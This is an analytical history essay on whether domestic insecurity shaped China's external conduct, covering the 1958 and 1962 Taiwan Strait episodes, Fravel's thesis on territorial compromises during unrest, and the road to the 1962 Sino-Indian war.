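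The way Mao ended the crisis points to external motives. On 30 September John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, called it unwise for Chiang to keep so many troops on the islands. The Chinese leaders suspected that Washington would trade the islands for Taiwan's permanent separation from the mainland. They decided to leave the Nationalists on Jinmen, because the islands still linked Taiwan to the mainland and let China create tension whenever it liked. Mao suspended the shelling on 6 October and later limited it to odd-numbered days. The steel campaign was still under way at home, so if Mao had needed the crisis mainly for the Leap, he would have had no obvious reason to ease it then. Zhou did tell the Soviet diplomat that continued US involvement would "educate" the Chinese people, but most of what he said was about driving Washington and Taipei apart.

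Mao also kept the risk of war low. He ordered his pilots not to cross the line over Jinmen and Mazu, and his gunners fired on Nationalist supply ships but not on their US escorts. Christensen's theory would predict this restraint, but a government that wanted to test a stronger opponent without fighting it would act the same way, so we cannot tell from the restraint which motive mattered more.

### Mobilisation without fear of unrest

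Mao saw little domestic trouble to distract people from in the late summer of 1958. He told the Supreme State Council that steel production would double that year to 11 million tons, reach about 30 million in 1959 and overtake the United States within seven years. He also expected grain output to double in 1959 and was already looking for industrial uses for the surplus. After touring the provinces in September, he told Wu that he was impressed by people's boundless energy. He was disastrously wrong about the harvest, but his motives depended on what he believed at the time.

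Mao came closest to a diversionary argument when he said that the crisis would help unity with the small non-Communist parties. People whom the Communist Party had criticised, he said, would now "feel a little bit more comfortable". This is a rally effect of sorts, and these people had real grievances, but Mao mentioned it as a welcome result in a long speech about American weakness. The translated documents do not discuss any unrest that the shelling might calm or any rival who threatened Mao's position. The domestic evidence from 1958 therefore shows a confident leader asking for more effort, and it would be a mistake to use it as an example of how Beijing acts when it fears its own people.

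### 1962: an invasion plan during the famine

In the speech of 5 September, Mao also said he did not expect an American attack, because the imperialists would leave a strong China alone and attack only "when we are shaking and crumbling". By 1962 that description fit China. The Great Leap had ended in famine, armed rebellions had broken out in at least five provinces in 1960 and 1961, and more than 140,000 refugees crossed into Hong Kong in May 1962 alone.

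Chiang thought he now had a chance to attack the mainland. *Containment and Engagement* (Turner, 2008) uses US archives to describe his plans. Chiang reminded American visitors that it was the Year of the Tiger, a good omen for an attack, and in March he promised action against the mainland in the "nearest future". He wanted to drop five teams of 200 soldiers south of the Yangtze. He expected them to overpower the local village defence forces and set off an uprising, which would bring army units over to the Nationalist side. He asked Washington for five large transport aircraft, some logistical support and its tacit agreement.

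Kennedy's advisers thought the plan would fail. At a White House meeting on 31 March the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called it nonsense, and nobody disagreed. But the advisers feared that Chiang would attack on his own if they turned him down, and Kennedy didn't want the Nationalists to say that the United States had failed them at the decisive moment. So they stalled by offering to prepare smaller aircraft that could carry one team instead of five, train the crews in the United States for six months, and hand the planes over only if both governments agreed that an operation was feasible.

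Beijing could not easily tell this policy apart from support for Chiang. Senior Americans made a series of visits to Taipei to restrain him, but the public saw declarations of friendship. Kennedy chose Admiral Alan Kirk as ambassador partly because an expert in amphibious warfare could challenge Chiang's invasion plans on military grounds. But Kirk had commanded the US naval forces at the Normandy landings, so his appointment could equally suggest that he was going to help Chiang invade. US troops were also moving into Thailand because of the fighting in Laos. Turner adds that some evidence, though inconclusive, indicates that Beijing had heard of the airdrop plan and believed Washington had agreed to it.

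By late May China's leaders had decided that the threat was real, and in June they sent five divisions to the coast, by Fravel's count. US intelligence counted seven, with perhaps five more on the way, and called the deployment the largest movement of Chinese troops since the Korean War.

### Diversion or defence

In June, the *Daily Mail* and the *Christian Science Monitor*, both quoted in a press digest on Taiwan Today, suggested that Beijing might want to distract its people from their troubles. Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, thought that an attack on the coastal islands might be meant to raise morale at home. The CIA warned that such an attack was possible, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed this view as alarmist. The State Department thought that the Chinese were genuinely, if excessively, worried about an invasion.

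China's next step supports the State Department's interpretation. The ambassadors' talks had resumed in Warsaw in 1958, and China's ambassador there, Wang Bingnan, asked his US counterpart, John Cabot, for a special meeting. A government looking for a confrontation would have had little reason to do this. In June 1962 the party had far more to distract people from than in August 1958, and Chiang's threats gave it an excuse to attack Jinmen, but it asked for a meeting instead.

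Chiang's plan also threatened party rule unusually directly, because his soldiers were supposed to start a revolution that would put him back in power rather than seize disputed territory. Such a plan would have alarmed China's leaders at any time, but only the famine made it even remotely plausible, so domestic weakness probably magnified the danger. The United States believed that Chiang's army could not conquer China by itself and saw no sign that widespread organised resistance was likely.

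### The assurance in Warsaw

*Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Ball to President Kennedy* (1962) proposed telling Beijing that Washington had no intention of supporting an invasion, and warning that an attack on the coastal islands might lead to a wider war with the United States. Kennedy approved the proposal. George Ball at first preferred to send the message through British diplomats in Beijing, who might get a faster and franker reply.

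On 22 June Averell Harriman, the senior State Department official for the Far East, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his house for a drink and gave him the first assurance. Harriman's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he explained Kirk's appointment, denied any intention of encouraging Chiang and told Dobrynin that Cabot would give Wang the same information the next day. When Harriman mentioned the US treaty with Taiwan, Dobrynin seemed surprised that Washington might help defend the coastal islands, and Harriman replied, "Why not?"

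On 23 June Cabot told Wang that the US government had "no intention" of supporting a Nationalist attack "under existing circumstances", and that Chiang could not launch one without US consent. That restriction came from an exchange of notes in December 1954 accompanying the defence treaty, so China now benefited from part of the alliance it had tried to prevent with artillery. On 27 June Kennedy said publicly that the United States opposed the use of force in the strait and that its commitment to Taiwan was defensive.

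Christensen's argument about threats and assurances in Korea helps to explain why this worked. Washington gave Beijing a warning and a reassurance together. The reassurance was fairly easy to believe because Chiang could not carry out his airdrops without American planes, and Kennedy's public statement would have made a reversal embarrassing. Newspaper leaks about the Warsaw meeting left Chiang fuming that Washington was "shaking hands" with the Communists. An American promise in October 1950 would have been harder to believe, because the US army was already advancing towards the Chinese border.

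The words "under existing circumstances" still left room for a change of policy. Kennedy privately told two CIA officials that he would not entirely rule out backing an attack if conditions on the mainland became bad enough. Turner suspects that Kennedy was telling Chiang's sympathisers what they wanted to hear. But the remark suggests that Mao had some reason to fear what foreigners would do to a crumbling China, and that US restraint depended in part on the party staying in control.

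Fravel treats June 1962 as a use of force that US policy averted. The US assurance may instead have averted a misunderstanding, since the Chinese troops were probably there for defence and Washington had been holding Chiang back for months. Either way, the episode fits the idea that regime insecurity magnifies an external threat but does not create one. Once the threat receded, the leaders no longer had a reason to fight, even though the famine's effects were still severe. The episode cannot show whether they cared more about the country or the party, because the assurance made both safer.

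Relations improved for a few weeks. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, conveyed Beijing's appreciation through British diplomats, and in July Wang told Harriman that the two governments might now reach further understandings. The improvement had ended by autumn, and the scare had meanwhile made India's advance in the Himalayas look more threatening to Beijing. In the strait, however, the assurance lasted. In October Chiang began landing teams of about 20 agents on the mainland, and the Chinese army wiped out every team. Beijing protested publicly, but a Chinese foreign ministry official reportedly said the raids caused little concern because of the understanding in Warsaw.

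## Territorial compromises in periods of unrest

Fravel's 2005 article makes the fullest case that Chinese rulers facing trouble at home tend to make peace with other countries. Part of its evidence comes from the spring of 1962, when China's leaders were watching Taiwan for signs of an invasion while their diplomats arranged border talks that would give land to North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan.

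### What Fravel counted

Fravel listed every territorial dispute the People's Republic had between 1949 and 2005 and noted when China offered to divide the land or drop a claim. He then compared those dates with periods of serious unrest. Because he had limited access to the party's archives, he supplemented the usual party histories and memoirs with provincial gazetteers, border police training manuals and interviews in Beijing.

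China offered a compromise in seventeen of its twenty-three disputes and settled seventeen, with fifteen disputes in both groups. Its offers to India and Bhutan had produced no settlement by 2005. It recovered Hong Kong and Macao without giving up any land, because Britain and Portugal decided that the disadvantages of keeping them outweighed the benefits. In the remaining four disputes, over Taiwan and the Paracel, Spratly and Senkaku islands, China had neither offered a compromise nor reached a settlement.

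Whether China offered to compromise depended heavily on the kind of dispute. It offered compromises in all sixteen frontier disputes, one of the four offshore disputes and none of the three homeland disputes. The frontier record is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because six of those disputes came from what was once a single border with the Soviet Union.

The table groups thirteen of the seventeen compromises by the unrest Fravel links them to. It leaves out Bhutan, the western part of the Russian border, and two island transfers that had no domestic cause.

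| Unrest | Neighbour | Disputed land (sq km) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet, 1959 | Burma | 1,909 | 18% |
| | Nepal | 2,476 | 6% |
| | India (offer only) | 125,000 | 26% |
| Famine and Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea | 1,165 | 40% of a crater lake |
| | Mongolia | 16,808 | 29% |
| | Pakistan | 8,806 | 60% |
| | Afghanistan | about 7,381 | none |
| Tiananmen, 1989 | Soviet Union (eastern border) | about 1,000 | 52% of river islands |
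| | Laos | 18 | 50% |
| | Vietnam | 227 | 50% |
| Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan | 2,420 | 22% |
| | Kyrgyzstan | 3,656 | 32% |
| | Tajikistan | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamir mountains |

These shares measure how much of its claim China gave up, which can differ greatly from how much land it handed over. China got 60 per cent of the land it disputed with Pakistan, for instance, but had to transfer 1,942 square kilometres. Under the offer to India, China would have given up a very large claim but hardly any land that it held.

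### The revolt in Tibet

The Chinese army occupied Tibet in 1951, but the party had few Tibetan officials and governed through the Dalai Lama and the existing institutions. In the mid-1950s armed uprisings began in Kham, an ethnically Tibetan part of Sichuan province, and spread westward. By early 1959 perhaps more than 50,000 rebels (estimates range from 23,000 to 200,000) controlled most of Tibet outside Lhasa, Shigatse and the main highways.

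Before the revolt reached its height, China had shown little interest in settling its Himalayan borders. Zhou Enlai and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, touched on the subject in 1954 and agreed not to pursue it. Nepal asked for talks in 1956, but China put them off. Talks with Burma stalled in early 1957, when China rejected Burmese demands over four areas.

The revolt in Tibet made China's open border disputes a much greater problem. The army did not yet garrison the whole Tibetan border, rebels were escaping to the south, and China's leaders believed that India was letting them operate from its territory. On 25 August 1959, Chinese troops pursuing rebels clashed with Indian troops at Longju. On 8 September, Mao called a Politburo meeting, which agreed to prepare for a negotiated settlement of the entire border with India. Zhou wrote to the Burmese prime minister, Ne Win, on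 24 September to reopen talks, and on 9 October he told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was ready to negotiate. In January 1960, the Standing Committee met in Hangzhou and chose mutual concessions with India. It extended that policy to China's other disputed borders and decided to settle quickly with Burma and Nepal.

Burma signed a preliminary agreement on 28 January, in which China accepted many of the demands it had refused three years earlier. Burma got a strategic highway, a salt mine and the watershed boundary it wanted in the north. Nepal's prime minister, Bishweshwar Koirala, reached a similar agreement in Beijing in March. Nepal kept most of the grazing land and mountain passes, and Nepal and China divided Mount Everest.

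In return, Nepal agreed to regulate movement across the border and allowed Chinese troops to carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory. Burma allowed similar operations against Nationalist soldiers still there. In regulations from May 1960, the General Staff told the army that stabilising the south-west quickly meant stabilising the exterior as well as the interior.

China refused to bargain, faced a revolt, made offers and then got help against the rebels, in the order Fravel's theory predicts. The army's own documents also link the border policy to the revolt. The evidence for every later episode is less complete.

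### Zhou's offer to Nehru

The attempt failed with India, the most important of Tibet's neighbours. China and India disagreed mainly about two areas. In the eastern Himalayas, India held the land up to the McMahon Line, which British and Tibetan representatives had agreed in 1914 and China had never recognised. In the west, China had built a road linking Xinjiang and Tibet across Aksai Chin, a high desert that India considered part of its region of Ladakh. Zhou arrived in Delhi on 20 April 1960 and spent nearly twenty hours in talks with Nehru.

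According to Fravel, Zhou proposed at his sixth meeting with Nehru that China would recognise India's position in the east if India accepted Chinese sovereignty over Aksai Chin. The Hindu's *Crossing the point of no return* (2012), which draws on declassified Chinese notes, holds that Zhou never openly or formally offered such a swap. The Indian minutes help explain the disagreement. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Talks between P.M. and Premier Chou En-lai* (1960), Zhou told Nehru on 23 April that they should discuss the western sector in relation to the others. Raghavan's *A Missed Opportunity* (2015) quotes Zhou as saying the next day that China's position in the west was "like India's position in the eastern sector". He was proposing a swap by analogy, and the Indians understood it. Their foreign secretary told Indian envoys abroad that China would accept the McMahon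 Line if India accepted the Chinese line in Ladakh.

Zhou had hinted at this concession long before the revolt reached its height. Around New Year 1957 he told Nehru that China should accept the McMahon Line because it was "an accomplished fact", although he later insisted that he had only promised to keep Chinese troops from crossing it. On 8 September 1959, the day the Politburo decided to negotiate, Nehru received a letter in which Zhou treated the land south of the line as historically Chinese. Zhou's offer in April 1960 was therefore partly to drop a claim that he had begun to press only seven months earlier. The revolt explains well why China wanted a settlement quickly, but it explains less about the terms, which would have left each side with roughly the land it already held.

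Nehru might have accepted something similar a year or two earlier. Until early 1960 he regarded Aksai Chin as something India could bargain away. In February the director of the foreign ministry's historical division persuaded him that India's claim to it was strong. Parliament and the press had already turned against any concession, partly because of a clash at the Kongka Pass in October 1959 in which five members of an Indian police patrol died. In March the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not cede territory without amending the constitution. Raghavan thinks distrust may have mattered most. Indian leaders believed the Chinese had deceived them over the maps and the road, and that a concession in Ladakh would only encourage Beijing to ask for more.

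Before the summit, Nehru's government had privately considered a compromise in which China would recognise Indian sovereignty over the parts of Ladakh it occupied, and India would let China stay there. The vice-president, Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan, described this to the British high commissioner as China conceding the "shadow" and India the "substance". But Zhou insisted that Aksai Chin had been under Chinese administration for two centuries, and he and Nehru agreed only to have officials examine the evidence.

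The Chinese delegation did not seem to believe that public opinion limited what Nehru could do. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, told Radhakrishnan that China also had people like J. P. Narayan, a prominent Indian campaigner for Tibet, "but the Chinese democracy controlled them". Yet he warned another Indian minister that if Beijing recognised the McMahon Line there would be "an explosion in China". The warning sounds like a bargaining tactic, since China had just accepted the same line as its boundary with Burma.

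Fear of the revolt in Tibet could lead Beijing to offer a compromise, but a settlement also required India's agreement. In a July 1960 note, the Chinese government concluded that India did not want a settlement, and blamed this on Indian fears that reforms in Tibet would make Indians more dissatisfied with their own government. Beijing had begun to treat the border dispute as part of the struggle over Tibet.

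### Famine and the flight from Xinjiang

The next group of settlements came during the famine. Grain production in 1960 was about three-quarters of its 1958 level. The Central Committee decided to send 25 million people to the countryside to relieve the cities.

In the spring of 1962 about 60,000 people, most of them Kazakhs and Uyghurs, fled from northern Xinjiang into the Soviet Union, and violent protests broke out in Yining, a town near the border. China had only eight frontier posts and 110 soldiers on that stretch of the border. Fravel's article at one point mistakenly dates the flight to April and May 1960. The Xinjiang Foreign Affairs Office (1962) cabled Beijing on 21 April 1962 that around 2,000 people had left Tacheng County since the 10th, and the CIA's *The Sinkiang Exodus of 1962* and Kraus's *Laying Blame for Flight and Fight* (2019) also give the year as 1962.

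Chinese leaders believed that Moscow had encouraged the exodus with propaganda broadcasts and false identity papers. Using Chinese and Russian archives, Kraus shows that they also recognised causes at home, including severe shortages and tension between minorities and the party. Kraus sees Mao's continued influence in the angry exchanges with Moscow that followed. If that is right, Mao kept control of foreign policy when he withdrew from running the economy.

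China had turned down Pakistan's requests for border talks in 1959 and 1961, and Mongolia's in 1957 and 1960. On 28 February 1962 it agreed to consider talks with Pakistan, and on 13 April it approached Mongolia. When the Mongolians did not answer, Zhou pressed their ambassador in early May. In June he discussed the border with the North Korean ambassador. By the end of the year China had draft or final agreements with all three.

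The exodus cannot explain the reply to Pakistan, which came about six weeks before the flight from Tacheng. The approach to Mongolia came only three days after the first departures that the Xinjiang office counted. The famine is a more likely cause of both. In January, three foreign policy advisers had written to Zhou and other leaders, arguing that economic recovery required less tension abroad.

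The famine does not explain the timing well either. China refused to talk to Mongolia and North Korea in 1960 and to Pakistan in 1961, when the famine was already devastating the country, so severe hunger was evidently not enough to make the leaders compromise. They may have needed time to accept how long recovery would take. They may also have compromised because India and Taiwan were putting new pressure on them in early 1962, which would make the cause partly external.

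China also gained less from its concessions than it had in 1960. It conceded about 12,000 square kilometres to Mongolia and most of the disputed area around Changbai Mountain to North Korea, and in 1963 it gave up its whole claim to Afghanistan's Wakhan corridor. In Fravel's account, it gained mainly quiet borders and a set of agreements to hold up as an example to Moscow. He mentions no help as concrete as Nepal's permission to pursue rebels.

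North Korea may not have offered help. Fravel's interviews indicated that China pushed for the talks. In *Contested border*, Shen and Xia draw on archives in China and Taiwan and documents from South Korea, and find that Pyongyang saw China's difficulties as an opportunity and proposed a settlement itself. The two sides negotiated and signed a treaty in only six months. If Shen and Xia are right, domestic weakness still explains why China conceded the land, but it did so because North Korea exploited that weakness, not in exchange for help against an internal enemy.

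China even negotiated with the Soviet Union, the country it blamed for the exodus. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Yi-ta Incident, 1962*, China expelled all Soviet diplomats from Xinjiang and waged a fierce campaign there against Soviet "revisionism". Its leaders had nonetheless decided in the spring of 1962 to seek border talks, and they approached Moscow in April 1963 after strengthening their frontier posts. By August 1964 negotiators had agreed in principle on how to divide the islands in the Amur and Ussuri rivers. They planned to meet again on 15 October, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power the day before. Mao had also told a Japan Socialist Party delegation in July that China had not yet settled its account for land lost to the tsars. He soon dismissed the remark as empty talk, but Soviet leaders decided that he still wanted the land, and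 the talks did not resume as planned.

### After Tiananmen

After the party crushed the protests of 1989, Deng Xiaoping tried to protect its rule by keeping order, continuing economic reform and avoiding quarrels abroad. Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, said in 1990 that diplomacy was "the extension of internal affairs". Western sanctions had made good relations with neighbours more valuable, and China especially wanted to support the remaining socialist governments.

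The biggest settlement was with the Soviet Union. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted China's long-standing demand that the border follow the main channel of the rivers, but China still insisted on settling the eastern and western parts of the border together. After Tiananmen it dropped this condition, the talks sped up, and in 1991 the two governments signed an agreement on the eastern part. The terms were almost identical to the consensus of 1964, so the crisis explains China's hurry to settle much better than it explains the terms.

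China and Laos opened talks in early 1990 and divided their small disputed area evenly the next year. Talks with Vietnam took longer because of bitterness from the 1979 war, minefields along the border, and opposition to compromise in both countries. The Chinese army reportedly withdrew its representatives from the border working group in protest at the concessions. The two governments agreed on principles in 1993 but did not sign a treaty until 1999, so Tiananmen explains the start of the process better than its end. China also signed agreements with India in 1993 and 1996 to keep the border calm, and in 1996 it reportedly offered again to exchange claims in the east for claims in the west.

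These neighbours could do little about discontent in Beijing, but they offered trade, diplomatic ties and calm borders, which helped the party indirectly by supporting growth and letting its leaders concentrate on domestic problems. Even so, this episode is the clearest case of leaders compromising on territory to protect party rule rather than the country. China's northern border was becoming safer and the Soviet Union weaker, so a government concerned only with territory could have waited and pressed for better terms.

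### Xinjiang and the new states of Central Asia

Xinjiang had an unprecedented number of demonstrations, bombings, assassinations and armed clashes during the 1990s. The unrest was small compared with the Tibetan revolt, but it came soon after Tiananmen and on the border of newly independent Muslim-majority states, where the party feared Uyghur separatists would find support.

China claimed more than 34,000 square kilometres from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which were in a poor position to resist, but it settled for a small part of this. Talks with Kazakhstan started less than a year after the Soviet collapse and led to a first agreement in 1994. An agreement with Kyrgyzstan followed in 1996. Civil war delayed talks with Tajikistan, but in 2002 China gave up all but about 1,000 square kilometres of a claim to the Pamir mountains that it had pressed since the late nineteenth century.

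The Central Asian governments supported Chinese repression in Xinjiang by giving China direct help against separatists. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, arrested suspected militants, dissolved political parties and closed newspapers. Kyrgyzstan's president, Askar Akayev, promised that no group would use his country as a base against China. The border talks also grew into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that works partly on counter-terrorism.

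The best document for this episode is a leaked 1996 directive on Xinjiang, in which the Central Committee told officials to secure the border and use diplomacy to get neighbouring states to "limit and weaken" separatist activity. It was issued two years after the first Kazakh agreement, so it is better evidence for the later settlements than for the first. China also had a reason unrelated to the unrest to begin talks in 1992, because three new countries had just inherited part of its disputed border with the Soviet Union.

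### How well the theory fits

Fravel identifies six periods of unrest, three involving ethnic minorities near the border and three involving political instability in the country as a whole. Five of the six brought compromises. Two of these, the famine and the Xinjiang exodus, overlapped in 1962 and count as one episode, which leaves four separate cases that support the theory.

The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, is the exception. China made no territorial offers during its most chaotic years, up to 1969. Fravel's explanation is that senior leaders had created the disorder deliberately, so it did not at first reflect a threat from society, and that the foreign ministry largely stopped working at the worst point. This is reasonable, though it narrows the theory after the fact. The episode also suggests that leader security works differently from regime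 security. Many senior officials risked losing their posts in those years, but a neighbour could not protect them from a purge by Mao in exchange for land.

Regime insecurity is not the only reason China has compromised over territory. In the three cases without a domestic cause, China wanted to keep border clashes with Burma from growing (1956), to help North Vietnam against the United States (1957) and, most likely, to strengthen relations with Russia (2004).

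Fravel also uses "regime insecurity" for two different dangers. The Tiananmen protests threatened the party's rule over the whole country. The rebels in Tibet and the separatists in Xinjiang wanted to detach a region, and could have succeeded without bringing down the government in Beijing. Any Chinese government would have wanted to keep these regions, so the concessions of 1960 and the 1990s served national security as well as the party. The evidence for compromise is strongest in these frontier cases, where the exchange of land for help is easiest to see, and weaker where only party rule was in danger.

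### Foreign rivals as the explanation

The main alternative explanation is that China settled with small neighbours to strengthen itself against large rivals. *The Pragmatic Dragon* (Hyer 2015) points out that the settlements of the 1960s came when tensions were rising with the Soviet Union, India and the United States. A government facing three powerful opponents would want fewer disputes even if its own population were calm.

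Fravel had already considered this kind of argument. He points out that China made its offers to Burma, Nepal and India before Moscow withdrew its experts in July 1960, while relations with the Soviet Union were still cordial. Rivalry with India is also an unlikely reason for China to offer India a deal. For the 1990s, he notes that China's defence spending and training changed little as American power grew, and that China had signed all but one of its Central Asian agreements before US forces arrived in the region in late 2001.

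His reply is less convincing for 1962. Fravel argues that if China had feared Moscow, it would have sought these settlements after the Soviet experts left in 1960, and it did not. But China did not seek them during the worst of the famine either, so the same objection applies to his own explanation. He is more convincing when he says that some of the partners were of little use against Moscow. Pakistan belonged to an anti-communist alliance, and North Korea was already on China's side in the ideological dispute. He also grants that China wanted the Mongolian and North Korean treaties partly to encourage a settlement with the Soviet Union. In 1962 the leaders faced famine at home and pressure on several borders, and both probably contributed to their decision to settle.

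### Problems with "delay"

Fravel's theory depends on the claim that China was delaying when it was not compromising. In *State strategy in territorial conflict*, Taffer argues that this category is confused because Fravel treats delay, cooperation and escalation as alternatives, while a government can use force in order to put off a settlement and preserve its claim. In the 1962 war, for example, China defeated India and then withdrew to roughly the line it had held before. Fravel calls this escalation, although the fighting left the dispute unresolved and China's claim intact. Taffer also thinks that Fravel defines cooperation too narrowly compared with delay and escalation.

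This barely affects Fravel's record of compromises, because an offer to divide land is a fairly clear event. It matters more for what he infers from the years of delay. Delay can mean that leaders saw no need to act, that they were waiting to become stronger, or that they were using threats to hold their position. A count that combines these policies cannot show which one leaders gave up during unrest.

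Compromise can also invite later challenges. Fravel argues that China's military strength on land made its concessions less likely to look weak, but *Territorial Dispute Initiation by Weaker States* (Chong Chen, 2018) gives some reason for doubt. Using data on territorial claims from 1816 to 2001, Chen found that weaker states were more likely to start disputes with stronger ones that had given way in the past. Zhou came to a similar view of India. In October 1962 he told the Soviet ambassador that China had pulled its troops back 20 kilometres on its own initiative after the failed talks, and that India had perhaps mistaken this for weakness and moved in. His account was self-serving, since war was twelve days away, but it suggests that failed conciliation had made China's leaders more suspicious.

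Fravel's evidence comes from a single country, as Chen points out, and Fravel presents it as a first test of a more general idea. He cites a few parallels elsewhere, such as Iraq's 1975 border compromise with Iran, which helped Baghdad crush a Kurdish rebellion. China now has fewer opportunities for this kind of bargain. By 2005 it had settled fourteen of its sixteen frontier disputes, leaving only those with India and Bhutan, and Fravel expected the state's growing control of its border regions to make concessions there less likely. He suggested that where no territorial dispute remains, leaders facing unrest would make concessions to their neighbours on other matters.

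## The 1962 war with India

Chinese troops attacked India along the Himalayan border on 20 October 1962, the same year Beijing conceded land to Mongolia, North Korea and Pakistan. In 1960, China's leaders had wanted a settlement with India more than with any other neighbour, but Jawaharlal Nehru turned down Zhou Enlai's offer.

In *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, the China specialist John Garver reconstructs how China's leaders chose war, mainly from Chinese books published in the 1990s. These books quote Mao at length but seldom date the meetings they describe, and they don't always agree. In one, Lin Biao, the defence minister, tells an October meeting that Indian fire has killed or wounded ten Chinese. In another, Chen Yi, the foreign minister, gives the figure as 47. The fullest quotations from Mao are in a popular history by two long-serving soldiers, which the authorities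 soon banned. Garver finds that book credible, though Mao's words in all these accounts are more like recollections than minutes.

### The race for empty ground

The border had almost no troops on it when the dispute began in 1953. Even in 1961, about 9,000 square kilometres of the western sector, in and around Aksai Chin, remained unoccupied by either side. After the first clashes in 1959, Mao ordered Chinese forces to pull back 20 kilometres and stop patrolling, and in January 1960 the leadership also banned target practice and food gathering in that zone. But China measured the 20 kilometres from its own version of the line of control, and in the west it kept advancing. Fravel cites an Indian Intelligence Bureau report that by late 1961 China had set up as many as 21 new posts there and taken control of another 4,600 square kilometres.

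The bureau concluded that China would keep advancing until it met Indian soldiers. In November 1961 Nehru ordered the army to set up more posts in the disputed areas, which became known as the forward policy. Troops were to patrol as far as possible towards the border India claimed and "dominate" any Chinese posts already inside it. According to India's official history of the war, the government assumed that China was unlikely to use force against the new posts even where it could.

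In the spring and summer of 1962 India set up 36 posts in the west, some of them behind Chinese positions, and occupied about 3,000 square kilometres. India's foreign ministry reported a larger gain of more than 2,000 square miles (about 5,200 square kilometres) by the end of June. In the east India built another 34 posts, several of them north of the McMahon Line, the boundary India itself claimed there.

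Fravel's idea of declining bargaining power fits both governments' actions. India sent troops forward because it was losing the contest for empty land in 1961, and China's leaders turned to force after they began losing it in 1962.

### Armed coexistence

At first Chinese soldiers withdrew when they met a new Indian post, which encouraged India to build more. Mao called a meeting of the Central Military Commission and compared the Indian advance to pawns crossing the middle of the board in Chinese chess. The commission ordered troops to resume patrols and speed up road building. On 26 February 1962 China sent India a conciliatory note asking for negotiations. India replied on 13 March that China must first leave Aksai Chin.

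At a later meeting the leaders decided that Chinese troops would stop retreating and build posts around the Indian ones. They called this "armed coexistence". Mao described it as "You wave a gun, and I'll wave a gun." He insisted that nobody fire first without his personal approval.

The first exchange of fire to draw an official protest took place on 5 May. In July Indian headquarters allowed post commanders to shoot if the Chinese threatened their positions. The Chinese army told its soldiers to warn approaching Indians several times, and to prepare to defend themselves only if the Indians came within 50 metres. On 21 July the two sides fought for twenty minutes around a new Chinese outpost.

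Two days later Chen Yi met India's defence minister, Krishna Menon, at a conference on Laos in Geneva. According to the Chinese account, Menon told him there was no border problem, because Indian maps clearly showed where the border was. Chen proposed a joint announcement of future talks, and Menon declined. Nehru told parliament on 13 August that China had to withdraw before any negotiations. Later that month General Lei Yingfu, deputy head of the army's operations department, inspected the western sector and reported that the troops could no longer stop the Indian advance without firing.

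### From Dhola to the order for war

The confrontation then moved east. In June India had built a post at Dhola, below a high ridge called Thagla, just north of the McMahon Line. Chinese troops came down from the ridge in early September and surrounded it. Garver puts their number at 800. Fravel describes a company, a much smaller force, and says that reports of the Chinese numbers were deliberately exaggerated. The Indian public demanded action, and on 18 September a government spokesman announced that the army would drive the Chinese out of the area. Clashes followed on 20 and 24 September.

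China proposed talks again on 3 October. India rejected the proposal on 6 October, its third refusal to negotiate without preconditions, and created a new army corps for operations against China. The same day Mao and the Central Military Commission decided in principle on a large attack, and two days later the General Staff issued its advance order.

Two well-known Indian provocations came after this decision. On the night of 9 October, Indian troops began moving to outflank Thagla, and in the fighting that followed China lost 11 dead and 22 wounded. On 12 October, Nehru told reporters that the army had orders to "free our country". These events probably hardened the Chinese leaders' resolve and gave them a stronger case to present abroad, but they did not cause the original decision. However, Chinese intelligence had warned the leaders to expect an attack on Thagla around 10 October.

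At the enlarged Politburo meeting of 18 October, Mao argued that after a counterattack "the border will become stable" and the two governments could settle the boundary peacefully. Commanders in Tibet warned that snow would soon block the supply routes, which would postpone any large operation until mid-1963. By then Indian troops, who were short of winter clothing and food that autumn, might be much better prepared.

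### Two offensives and a withdrawal

According to Oriana Skylar Mastro, the war began at 5 a.m. on 20 October, when massed Chinese artillery opened fire on a weak Indian garrison in the Namka Chu valley, near Dhola. Chinese troops took the town of Tawang on 23 October and fought on in the west until 27 October. Zhou proposed talks on 24 October, and the Chinese army paused for three weeks. Nehru did not accept, and Indian forces attacked in the east on 14 November. China launched its second and much larger offensive on 18 November, broke the Indian defences in the east and reached the southern edge of the Himalayas. *Revealed! What Led To The 1962 War?* (Kumar, 2025) dates the Chinese ceasefire to 20 November. China then withdrew from most of the territory it had taken.

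According to Manjeet Pardesi, Nehru said after the war that China had wanted to expand and to humiliate India. There is good evidence that China wanted to humiliate India. China most wanted Aksai Chin, in the west, but its planners put their main effort in the east, where India could bring up more troops and so suffer a bigger defeat. The evidence that China wanted to expand is much weaker, since Fravel estimates that it may have gained about 1,000 square kilometres, far less than it overran during the war.

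By one account, Mao expected a decisive victory to bring at least thirty years of peace with India. China kept Aksai Chin and the border was quieter for a few years, but formal talks on the boundary did not begin until 1981. India nearly doubled the size of its army, raised ten mountain divisions for its northern borders and moved closer to the Soviet Union.

### How weakness at home entered the decision

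By the summer of 1962, China's leaders believed that foreign governments were exploiting the famine. In the June speech in which he also blamed Moscow, Zhou complained that "the Americans and Chiang exploit our dire straits". Wang Enmao, who ran Xinjiang for the party, said the unrest there was "absolutely not accidental". Fravel uses these remarks to show that the leaders saw the forward policy, the flight from Xinjiang and Chiang Kai-shek's mobilisation as parts of one pattern.

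But neither remark mentions India. Better evidence comes from the autumn. According to the military historian Xu Yan, Mao and his colleagues concluded in late September that Nehru felt safe pushing forward because of China's economic difficulties, its quarrel with Moscow, its preoccupation with the United States and Chiang, and the small number of troops it had left in Tibet. On 16 October Lei gave Mao a report on India's motives. Lei said several times that Nehru thought China "barks but does not bite" because its economy was in trouble and it had enemies on every side. Mao replied that in that case they had no choice but to fight.

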